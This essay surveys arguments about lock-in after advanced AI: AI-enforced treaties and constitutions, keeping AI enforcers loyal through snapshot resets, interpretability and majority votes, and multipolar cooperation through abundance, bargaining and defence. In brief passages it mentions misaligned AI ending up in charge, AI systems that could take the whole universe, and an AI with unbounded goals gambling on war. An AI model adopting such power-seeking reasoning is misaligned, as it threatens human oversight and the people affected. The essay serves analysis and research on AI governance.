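# Lock-in and lasting cooperation in visions of advanced AI societies

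## What lock-in and lasting cooperation mean

In writing about the long-run future, lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the world has far fewer likely outcomes. Human extinction is the clearest example. Several philosophers and AI researchers think advanced AI could make other kinds possible, because it could let a government, law or agreement last far longer than any has so far. Lock-in matters to descriptions of a good society after advanced AI because many of them assume that cooperation will last once it begins and that nobody will later seize everything.

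Two great powers could sign a treaty that bans certain weapons, divides the nearby stars between them, and has AI systems enforce these terms for the next million years. The philosopher William MacAskill sketched how such a treaty might work in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go. Each country would build its military and police AI to follow the treaty and let the other verify this. Verification would require great advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system's network. MacAskill thinks both sides might well want some treaty of this kind, to avoid the waste of economic conflict or war, though not necessarily one without an end date.

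For the treaty to hold, the AI systems would have to apply its terms to situations that no negotiator imagined, and they would have to keep the same goals from year one to year 900,000. The treaty would also fail if either country built a secret force of machines outside it, if a third power grew strong enough to overpower both, or if an invention suddenly let one signatory beat the other.

Even then, a treaty can outlast the cooperation between its parties. Cooperation, in the ordinary sense of the word, lasts only while the parties judge that they still gain from the arrangement. If after 300,000 years both populations wanted to end the treaty and the machines didn't let them, cooperation would have ended even though the treaty was still in force.

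### The basic terms

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They limit their argument to roughly human-level systems because they do not think it needs more capable ones, and because people understand human-level intelligence better than anything beyond it.

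They call an institution stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. By probability, they mean the odds that an imagined observer would give after watching millions of civilisations much like this one, while still treating the weather or the exact DNA of future people as chance. This definition avoids relying on one person's hunch or on the idea that the universe contains fully objective odds.

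The device lets a person today be unsure how stable the treaty is. One person might think there is a 50% chance that the treaty is of a kind that almost always lasts, and a 50% chance that it is of a kind that soon collapses. Another might think it carries a small, steady risk that adds up to even odds over a million years. Both give it the same chance at the start. If the treaty still stands after 10,000 years, the first person should be almost certain that it will last. The second has no reason to change their estimate of the risk, and should still give even odds on the next million years.

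In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) coined the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The concept is broader than world government. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. So could a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another, if it had so many followers that everyone else found it prudent to join. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

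Whether the million-year treaty creates a singleton depends on who commands its enforcers. If every armed machine in both countries obeys one shared text that nothing can overrule, the world has a single highest authority, even if the two governments look independent from day to day. Bostrom allows for a machine singleton that only enforces a few background conditions and goes almost unnoticed. If instead each power keeps its own forces and stays in the treaty because it would lose too much by leaving, the world remains multipolar, meaning that several independent powers each hold substantial strength. A singleton also doesn't have to make anything permanent except its own supremacy. For example, the voters of a world republic could keep changing its laws for as long as it existed.

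Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which all major technologies have been invented. It matters for the treaty because new weapons and new ways of organising people have often upset old arrangements, and no new ones would appear after that point.

### Three definitions of lock-in

Toby Ord gives the most intuitive definition of lock-in in *The Precipice* (2020). As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote him, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change".

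If a ruler who does not age commanded every army and police force on Earth, he could restore elections with one order, and nobody would stop him. But suppose he has never wanted to, and has arranged his own mind and his circle of advisers so that he never will. A million years later, he would still be in power. Everything about this world would be easy for him to change and hard for his subjects to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject Ord's wording because it does not settle whose ability to make changes counts. The problem gets worse when the beings in charge were built to dislike certain changes. MacAskill makes a closely related complaint about any definition that depends on whether escape is possible, arguing that rulers who could alter society but never do are among the central cases "lock-in" should cover.

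A defender of Ord could reply that a will so firmly fixed is itself an obstacle, so change really is almost impossible. That seems a fair reading, but "impossible" then means little more than "very unlikely", and the definition becomes one about probability.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of probability. A feature becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. Suppose that before the treaty is signed, a well-informed observer gives 40% to one power absorbing the other, 30% to a merger, and 30% to the two staying separate. If she gives 95% to their staying separate after the signing, then the signing was a lock-in event, even if someone keeps the theoretical power to undo it. The case of the ageless ruler also counts as lock-in, provided the observer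 could see that he would never change his mind.

Lock-in in this sense can happen without a ruler or a plan. If many groups set off to settle space in different directions, and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible as a result, then disunity is locked in. The three worry most about global value lock-in, where all powerful actors come to hold values from a much narrower range and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. They count this as lock-in even if it eventually ends, as long as it lasts millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is. They admit that their approach does not distinguish a rash decision to fix today's best guess from the settled opinion of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to argument, but is unlikely to hear a new argument.

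MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence. An effect has this property if it could easily have failed to occur, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. His example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the creation of aligned superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability that does what its makers intend). In either case, the system of government might later change dramatically, but which country came to dominate could still affect how good the far future is likely to be.

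Lock-in and persistent path-dependence overlap heavily, and MacAskill sees no sharp line between them, because "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree. Still, an event can fit one definition and not the other. An event that permanently raised the chance of a democratic long-run future from 50% to 60% would be persistently path-dependent, though few people would call it lock-in. An event that permanently settled which of two powers prevails would be lock-in, but if nobody had any idea which power would be better, it would not change the expected value of the future. The definition by probability is more useful for asking whether an arrangement would last, while MacAskill's is better suited to asking whether it is worth trying to influence the arrangement now.

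### The arithmetic of persistence

If an arrangement has a constant chance *p* of failing in any year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. This chance is one half when *p* is roughly 0.69/*t*. To have even odds of lasting a million years, an arrangement therefore needs a yearly risk of failure of about 7 in 10 million.

| Chance of failing in a year | Survives 100 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives a million years |
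|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | practically nil | practically nil |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | practically nil |
| 7 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99% |

A treaty with a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of failing would seem secure to everyone who lived under it, but it would almost certainly fail long before the million years were up. So a good record over a century or two is not enough to distinguish the second row from the fourth. Small risks from different causes also add up. If the treaty could fail in five independent and equally likely ways, the risk of each would have to stay below about 1.4 in 10 million a year for the treaty to have even odds of lasting the million years.

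There is little reason to expect *p* to stay constant, however, and much of the disagreement about permanence is about how it would change. MacAskill describes a government that reaches "lock-in escape velocity" by securing itself for 10 years, using those years to secure the next 20, and using those to secure the next 40. If each span carries a 10% risk of collapse, the government has about a 17% chance of surviving the 17 spans needed to pass a million years. It would have almost no chance if its yearly risk stayed at the level of the first decade. If the risk per span also halves each time, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%. The government's prospects therefore depend on whether the risk actually falls in this way.

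The same reasoning also counts against the expectation that things will always stay in flux. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will probably enter one eventually. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years and above 99.99% within ten thousand. They argue that even if the yearly chance fell towards zero, a world where stable states had become permanently very unlikely would already be stable in that respect.

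### Rulers, values, procedures and shares

The answer to "Will it last?" depends on what "it" is. A ruler or ruling group may stay in power while its aims change. MacAskill notes that even a world dictator might later give up power or rethink their values, though he thinks serious reflection is less likely in someone who never has to face an opposing argument.

Values can outlive any ruler. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the examples of reverence for a particular religion and a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than that of any individual or regime, and he includes values that specify how they should be revised. He raises the possibility that the American founders will turn out to have established lasting values of this kind. Their liberal ideas have survived in modified but recognisable form for over 250 years,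 and could last far longer if AI-enforced institutions were built on them.

A rule that all future decisions must be democratic fixes the procedure but leaves the outcomes to the voters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find it plausible that the best institutions would be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. But voters can use a democratic procedure to abolish it, so making the procedure permanent means taking at least one decision away from them, namely whether to keep it.

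Finally, a division of resources can persist without agreement about values or a common institution. It needs only defence-dominance, which means that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. MacAskill applies this to star systems. If nobody can profitably conquer one, the first owners can keep their systems for as long as they like, so the method of initial allocation matters greatly. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Later trade and gifts could change the distribution, but it would still depend heavily on the starting shares.

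The treaty between the two powers combines these kinds. Its weapons ban fixes a value, and its partition of the stars fixes a division. If it sets up a joint court, it also fixes a procedure. One part could fail while the others held.

### Visions and trajectory analyses

A vision describes a desirable society after AGI, for example by presenting the treaty as a good way for two powers to live. Trajectory analysis covers what is likely to happen, including whether the two powers would ever sign the treaty and what would probably follow if they did not. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, is trajectory analysis. He thought it more likely true than not, and held that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue mostly that very stable institutions would be feasible, and only briefly discuss whether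 anyone would build them, so their central claim is neither a vision nor trajectory analysis.

Published visions fall roughly into five overlapping groups, which can be combined. Most describe the settled state in more detail than how society would reach it.

- **Cooperation through abundance:** AI makes everyone so rich, and bargaining so cheap, that fighting over shares stops being worth the risk.
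- **Liberal pluralism:** many communities live by their own values, none may impose its values on the rest, and everyone has an exit right, a protected ability to leave one community for another.
- **Waypoints:** humanity aims for a safe intermediate condition and puts off permanent choices until it understands more.
- **Bargains with AI:** humans accept a limited part of the universe from AI systems that could take all of it, in return for survival and a good life within that part.
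- **Extrapolated preferences:** AI systems work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on the result.

These groups want very different things to be permanent. A bargain with AI is worthless unless the division holds. Pluralists want to leave the contents of the future open, but they need the right to exit to be nearly unbreakable. Supporters of waypoints want to settle as little as possible early, but some deals are harder to reach later. As Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out, some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. Two powers that cannot tell which will be stronger may both accept an even split of the stars, but once one knows it is ahead, it has much less reason to sign.

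## The view that AI could make one political order permanent

A political order would be hardest to end if no outsider could overturn it and no insider ever wanted to. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make such an order technically possible. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AI systems and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

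To enforce one constitution forever, including a ban on biological weapons, a world government would need a record of what the constitution means, and officials and soldiers who act on that record. It would also have to keep their aims from changing and prevent any rival from growing strong enough to defeat it.

### Storing the constitution as a mind

A written ban on biological weapons lasts as long as somebody copies the text, but the text won't settle every case. In the year 40,000, an engineer might build a microscopic machine that spreads from robot to robot and disables them. Whether that counts as a biological weapon depends on what the founders were trying to prevent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing the ban's goal as one or more minds, either emulations of human brains or AI systems designed to interpret the rules. In a hard case, officials would start a fresh copy of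 the stored mind, explain the case and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

A stored mind is a long string of bits, and error correction can protect bits extremely well. Suppose each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. Over a billion years, almost every bit would flip at least once. If the government instead stores three copies of each bit and resets all three to the majority value every day, a bit is lost only if two of its copies flip on the same day. The chance of that happening over a billion years is about 2 in 10 billion, so a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would still end up with about two million wrong bits. With five copies of each bit, the entire petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

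Fires and earthquakes can destroy whole buildings, so the government would also keep copies of the archive at distant sites. If each of five sites had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing its copy on any day, and staff restored any lost copy by the next day, the chance of losing all five at once in a billion years would be about 0.04%.

Both calculations assume that failures are independent. This is reasonable for stray radiation and local earthquakes, but not for disasters that strike the whole planet. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1-in-10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a permanent collapse. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. They expect an AI institution to do far better. Large asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humans mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops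 need, whereas machines could run on nuclear power or stored fuel until the sky cleared.

### Replacing human supporters

Human officials could ignore the stored mind's rulings. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that even dictators depend on supporters, who can desert or overthrow them. An army, police force and civil service of loyal AI systems would remove that dependence.

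This step requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody has solved it, but argue that the founders of a permanent order would face an easier version. They would need only human-level systems, and they could inspect them with slow and expensive methods because they could forbid anyone from running a faster, less carefully checked competitor. The systems' values would also only have to be close to the intended ones. For example, a system that enforced the weapons ban could misjudge odd cases as long as it stopped every flagrant violation.

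However, only a government that already dominates the world has the second of these advantages. A country that won dominance in a race would start with the AI systems it had built during the race, which it might have had little time to inspect. The three authors think that if alignment failed altogether, misaligned AI systems would probably end up in charge.

### Goals mixed with knowledge

Storing a perfect copy of the original mind doesn't keep the working systems loyal, because they have to learn. An AI inspector must keep up with new chemistry, new machines and new ways of hiding things. If its goals were stored in a separate file, the government could protect that file and let everything else change. But human values seem to consist of many intuitions, habits and patterns of thought that aren't clearly separate from the rest of the mind. If AI systems are similar, learning new facts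 could change their goals. Their goals also depend on concepts that may shift. For example, an inspector that came to understand life differently might mean something different by "biological". Error correction can't prevent these changes, because it only prevents accidental damage to data, and the changes would come from processing the data correctly.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that they cannot rule this out, but reply that an institution can remain loyal even if some of its members drift. Systems that do short tasks can return to a tested state after each one. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a regime that continually replaces its whole AI workforce with fresh copies of one loyal snapshot. A system whose research requires months of accumulated knowledge can't start afresh every day, but copies that have spent less time on the subject could check each new design before anyone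 uses it. Testers could also put systems through simulated crises and examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

Telling drift from learning is harder. Suppose an inspector studies the microscopic machines for ten years and concludes that the ban should not cover them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would have less-informed copies question it. If a fresh copy reads a fair summary of the inspector's reasoning and concludes that the inspector has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken, that suggests drift. A conclusion that depends on the order in which the inspector heard the arguments is also a bad sign. For the most important decisions, the government could start many fresh copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them discuss it. If they still disagreed, it could choose a poor but safe option and keep its systems away from whatever argument caused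 the disagreement. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy, or all technological progress.

This is a good answer for a government that accepts stagnation, but it is less convincing for one that wants to apply old goals to a changing world. In the year 900,000, a fresh copy of the interpreter would know nothing about the society it had to judge, and would have to learn about it from systems that had been changing all along. It could criticise the summaries it received, but would still depend on those systems to write them. Even a government that accepted stagnation would end within one or two billion years if it stopped inventing before it could leave Earth, because the ageing Sun would make the planet uninhabitable. Researchers have begun testing existing models to see how often learning changes an AI system's goals.

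The reply also has a philosophical limit, which its authors point out. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers reliably discover, institutions that keep reflecting may end up with similar values wherever they start. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could make their original values permanent. They add that constantly resetting and testing minds could be a grave wrong if AI systems have moral status, although this might not stop an unscrupulous ruler.

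### Majority votes and shared errors

To counter drift that is effectively random, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose a majority vote among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of giving the wrong ruling, the probability that at least two of three copies err and produce a wrong majority is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The last column of the table adds a 0.1% chance that a single cause, such as a flaw in their common training or a convincing but wrong argument, misleads every copy at once.

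| Copies voting | Chance of a wrong ruling if errors are independent | With a 0.1% common cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10003% |

If the government made one such decision a year, and any wrong ruling would destroy it, seven independent copies would give it about a 71% chance of lasting a million years. With the common cause, it would have a 50% chance of lasting about 700 years, even if it consulted seven million copies.

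Existing AI models share many of their errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes in which 28 language models judged factual claims, mathematical solutions and computer programs. When one model answered the same question several times, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, so a majority vote of three answers barely improved on a single answer. The correlation averaged about 0.6 between openly available models from different families.

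Li and Hai also derived the error that remains with infinitely many equally accurate and equally correlated voters. It is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*), where *p* is the chance that one voter is right, *ρ* is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are right 99% of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 0.13%. Infinitely many of them would err more than four times as often as three equally accurate but independent voters.

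Answering legal questions is closer to interpreting a constitution. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

More capable models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

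These mistakes concern facts and law, not loyalty, so they show only that copies and similar models make poor independent checks on one another. Given centuries, a government could train its judges separately on different material. Shared errors also threaten accuracy more than permanence. If every copy misreads the weapons ban in the same way every time, the government will enforce a slightly different ban from the one its founders intended, but could still do so forever. Only a shared error that led the copies to abandon the constitution, or to lose control of the world, would end the government.

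### Preventing rivals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance, and ask whether it could keep that dominance. It could run loyal AI systems in numbers far exceeding the human population, and in principle assign one to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, one AI system for each of the world's eight billion people would have cost around $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computation has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade, and AGI could make the world much richer.

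They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The government would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and from leaving to found a civilisation beyond its reach. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since one successful hack might do more damage where power is centralised than where it is divided. The public might still have power even if the government could stop a revolution, because a constitution could let voters change the laws while AI systems prevented anyone from changing them by force.

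These arguments are about what is feasible, not what is likely. The three authors consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less certain about alignment and drift. On those two points, they know of no specific credible objection to total stability, but cannot rule out every source of change. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a government could achieve that by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they consider the case robust enough to give this at least a 20% chance of being possible. The chance that such a society will exist must be lower, since somebody would also have to gain enough power, want to build it and succeed.

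Aliens are the outside threat they take most seriously, because another civilisation could already be stronger at first contact. The models they cite suggest that first contact is probably billions of years away. About 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space should leave only a few dozen nearby galaxies within reach, so an institution that controlled all of them would never meet an outsider again.

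### Immortal rulers, designed successors and fixed minds

MacAskill adds several ways values could persist without AI systems enforcing a constitution. One is for the same people to stay alive. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that ended ageing would have a weaker effect, because rulers also lose power in other ways. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer without ageing.

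People could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences their makers choose, and thinks parents may eventually choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who could design citizens never to rebel wouldn't need to watch them. The same power could freeze values in a free society. If moral progress depends partly on new generations who see things differently, it might stop once each generation could make the next one agree.

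Finally, people might modify their own minds. A believer could choose to become permanently certain of one religion, or a party member could make their loyalty irrevocable to prove it was sincere. Even a less drastic choice could be hard to undo, because someone who chose to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, would have no motive to reverse the change. These choices matter most for the long run if the people making them hold power for a very long time.

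Taking all the mechanisms together, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future could only be very good or very bad, with even odds today, such a fall would mean that a well-informed observer in 2100 would put the odds at roughly 79 to 21 in one direction or the other. Most of the long-run outcome would still be open. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement rather than the output of a model, and he is not confident that the events behind it will occur.

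A reader who commented on MacAskill's summary of his essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better?*, offered a simpler argument. Changes in technology, the economy and population drive much of the change in values and institutions. Those changes will slow greatly after a burst of growth and space settlement, so values and institutions will change more slowly. This seems plausible, but slower change isn't permanence. A political order with even a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year has almost no chance of lasting a million years.

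### Lock-in escape velocity

On the path that MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, a government uses each term in power to secure a next term twice as long. If every term carries a 10% risk of failure, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten terms and a 0.003% chance of surviving a hundred. It therefore eventually falls, even though its yearly risk halves with each term, from about 1% in a ten-year first term to 0.5% in the second and 0.25% in the third.

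If the risk of falling starts at 10% and halves each term, a government's chance of surviving for ever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 and so on, which comes to 81%. Nearly all the risk comes early, so a government that survived its first four terms, or 150 years, would have about a 99% chance of never falling. But each term is twice as long as the last, so halving the risk per term means cutting the risk per year to a quarter from one term to the next.

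MacAskill notes in a footnote that a regime has some chance of lasting for ever only if its risk of ending, added up over all future time, is finite. A risk that starts at 10% and halves each term meets this condition, because it adds up to 20%. A risk that falls more slowly may not. If it were 10% in the first term, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth, always 10% divided by the number of the term, the total would grow without limit. The government would have a 47% chance of surviving a thousand terms and a little under a quarter of a chance of surviving a million, and its chance would keep falling towards zero as the number of terms grew.

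Several things could lower the risk. In its first decades, the government could remove one source of coups by replacing human soldiers with AI systems, and its engineers would learn more about how to build stable AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that much of the cost of stability may be fixed. After a government has paid for systems that continually check its officials, further stability might be cheap, although they admit that the cost could rise instead. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025), MacAskill notes that lock-in would not require a grand plan at the start, because a group might first secure only its own position and fix particular laws or values later. He thinks a government could probably reach escape velocity already, before the technology for indefinite lock-in exists.

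Still, the figure of 81% depends on the assumption that the risk halves, and nobody has measured how quickly it would fall. A government can learn only from failures it survives. The risk is highest in the early terms, which might also be when AI would produce new weapons and rivals fastest. Some risks would also be outside the government's control. Even if it eliminated every other risk, a constant 1-in-a-million yearly chance of destruction from outside would reduce its chance of survival to 50% after about 690,000 years.

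### Karnofsky's doubts

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has argued that this could be the most important century in history because of advanced AI. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that argument. He thought technology could remove most of the reasons past rulers failed to stop their societies from changing, including death, generational change and the difficulty of monitoring everyone. His most extreme example was a virtual world of digital people, programmed to reset itself whenever any key feature changed.

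Competition between societies worried Karnofsky more. A government with complete control at home can still face attack from outside, and advances in technology would strengthen its enemies too. The economist Robin Hanson had raised this objection against him. Karnofsky replied that competition might end if one power gained a huge lead, if the great powers divided the galaxy between them, or if space settlements turned out to be easy to defend. But he called himself "far from confident" in his thinking on the subject.

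Karnofsky distinguished three kinds of long-run future. Governments might be able to make whatever they chose permanent, or the future might stay open, perhaps because people had deliberately protected its diversity. The third possibility lay between these two. Military competition might continue but have predictable results, with the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings taking over most of the galaxy. That outcome could be as uniform as any dictatorship, even if nobody had chosen it. Karnofsky thought most of his wider case would hold without lock-in, since this century would still be humanity's last chance to shape the transition to a world that humans no longer run.

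## The view that many powers could keep cooperating without a ruler

Several writers hope that the world will stay multipolar and become more peaceful after AGI arrives. They don't think that one government or machine has to command all the others. Independent powers could keep cooperating because each would do better that way, and because attacking a neighbour would rarely benefit the attacker. They have developed the parts of this case separately, some writing about wealth and others about negotiation, weapons or individual freedom.

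### Abundance

In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) argued that AI could expand production so much that people with opposed interests would come to prefer the same broad future. He calls such a future "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Relative wealth could even stay as it is, with billionaires building starships and the poorest people having only orbital spacecraft.

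Suppose two countries each hold half of the world's resources. If the total grows by 50% and one country takes 90% of it, the other loses 70% of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold and one country takes 90%, the other still ends up with 200 times what it had. Drexler adds that trying to take everything provokes resistance, so a country that aims for a share the others find fair can expect to do better.

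How much better depends on how the country values resources. Suppose it could either accept half of everything or take a gamble that leaves it with everything if it wins and one millionth if it loses. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of its resources is worth the same. Compared with accepting half, winning would double its share once, while losing would halve it about 19 times. It should gamble only if it is about 19 times as likely to win as to lose, a 95% chance. With linear utility, where every extra unit is worth the same, the possible gain and loss are almost equal, so a chance just under 50% is enough.

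The size of the total doesn't affect either calculation, so a country with logarithmic utility finds the gamble as tempting after thousandfold growth as before it. Drexler acknowledged the problem in a footnote to a 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. In the logarithmic model, a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 counts the same as a rise from $100 million to $200 million, but most people would care far more about the first. Abundance therefore reduces the temptation only if utility levels off faster than a logarithm does. The last row of the table uses one such utility function, *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the country's resources as a multiple of what it has today.

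| How the country values resources | Chance of winning needed, no growth | Chance of winning needed, thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit is worth the same | just under 50% | just under 50% |
| Every doubling is worth the same | 95% | 95% |
| Wants level off | 75% | 99.95% |

Growth can also deter a country with logarithmic utility from attempting a grab if failure would mean losing that growth. If failure left the country with only what it has today, it would need a 37% chance of winning to make the attempt worthwhile when the expected growth was 50%, and a 91% chance when the expected growth was a thousandfold.

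Both effects are strongest before the growth happens. Drexler stresses that his argument is about a single decision made with enormous growth ahead, and that a series of smaller decisions would be different. A country that has been rich for 10,000 years will judge a further doubling against the wealth it already has. So abundance is a better reason to start cooperating than to keep cooperating for a million years.

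The argument fails for status because growth cannot create more of it. If two countries each want to be the most powerful in the world, one of them must be disappointed however rich both become. Drexler thinks that general wealth would soften rivalry over status to some degree, but he calls the desire for power over others a remaining problem. Goals without an upper limit pose a similar problem. An AI system that valued its billionth star system as much as its first would have linear utility, and would gamble on war at roughly even odds. It might still prefer trade, because war destroys things. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything, the system would need about a 62.5% chance of winning instead of 50%, which is still well below the 95% needed under logarithmic utility.

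### Cheap bargaining

Powers that want a deal may still fail to reach one. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute privately, to everyone's benefit, if bargaining were cheap. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them costs so much that governments impose general rules instead. Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, suggests that AI could remove most of this cost. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

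In Krier's scheme, everyone has an AI agent that knows their wishes and bargains for them. If a child has asthma, the family's agent asks diesel lorries for a high fee to use the street, and each lorry's agent either pays or chooses another route. A neighbour in labour gets a clear road to the hospital at no charge. If a factory wants to pollute a poor district, the agents of 10,000 residents can immediately band together and name a single price. Some people would hold out for absurd sums, so Krier proposes a regular tax on whatever price an owner names.

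However, fast negotiation doesn't make people honest about what a deal is worth to them. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation secret, and either valuation could be the higher one, no voluntary procedure secures every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. If each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, even the best procedure loses about 16% of the possible gains from trade. AI agents might do better if they could prove to each other what their owners wanted.

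AI agents have also struggled with barter. Imas and Krishnan gave each language-model agent in a group one good and a different one to acquire, then let the agents trade in rounds. Very small groups did well, but in groups of 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half the trades succeeded. A central planner helped slightly. When the agents could issue IOUs, they never began to use them as money, although they could identify money as the sensible answer. Every trade succeeded once the researchers supplied money and an exchange. The exchange was frictionless, unlike a real one, and newer models may barter better. Still, the result suggests that somebody has to design the institutions that let agents cooperate.

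Whoever designs and runs the agents will also have interests. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, economists expect firms to build agents for profit, and they expect the results to depend on whether an agent works within one company's platform or across several. An agent that earned its maker a commission might not press its owner's case very hard.

Krier would keep the state. Its courts would have to make a haulier pay the clean-air fee, and its police would have to stop anyone building a biological weapon, since no price could make that acceptable. But no court can enforce a contract against the state itself. Krier takes this point from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later. Krier replies that public records and automated audits would give the state more to lose by breaking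 its promises.

Great powers also need a way to hold one another to agreements, but no court has authority over them. Their AI agents might quickly draft a treaty dividing the stars among them, but something else would have to make each power keep it.

### Defensive technology

Each power would have less reason to break the treaty if attacks usually failed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, centres his political programme on making defence easier. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that democratic and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, and he expects a war of all against all, then rule by the strongest, where it is hard. His examples of free societies with good defences are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia whose peoples long stayed outside the control of lowland states.

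"d/acc" stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technologies faster than destructive ones and choosing those that don't increase a central authority's power. In Buterin's scenario, a new virus spreads in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, pocket devices can detect the virus in one breath, and anyone can download instructions for making a vaccine. The outbreak ends within two months because 60% of people voluntarily take precautions, so no government needs emergency powers.

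This view relies heavily on defence because the alternatives are few. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi names three things that could in principle stop competition from leading to a future almost nobody chose: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong defensive advantage. Anyone who rejects a world government needs one of the other two. If defence is easy, coordination can be fairly weak, because a power that breaks its word gains little. Whether AI will favour defence is disputed.

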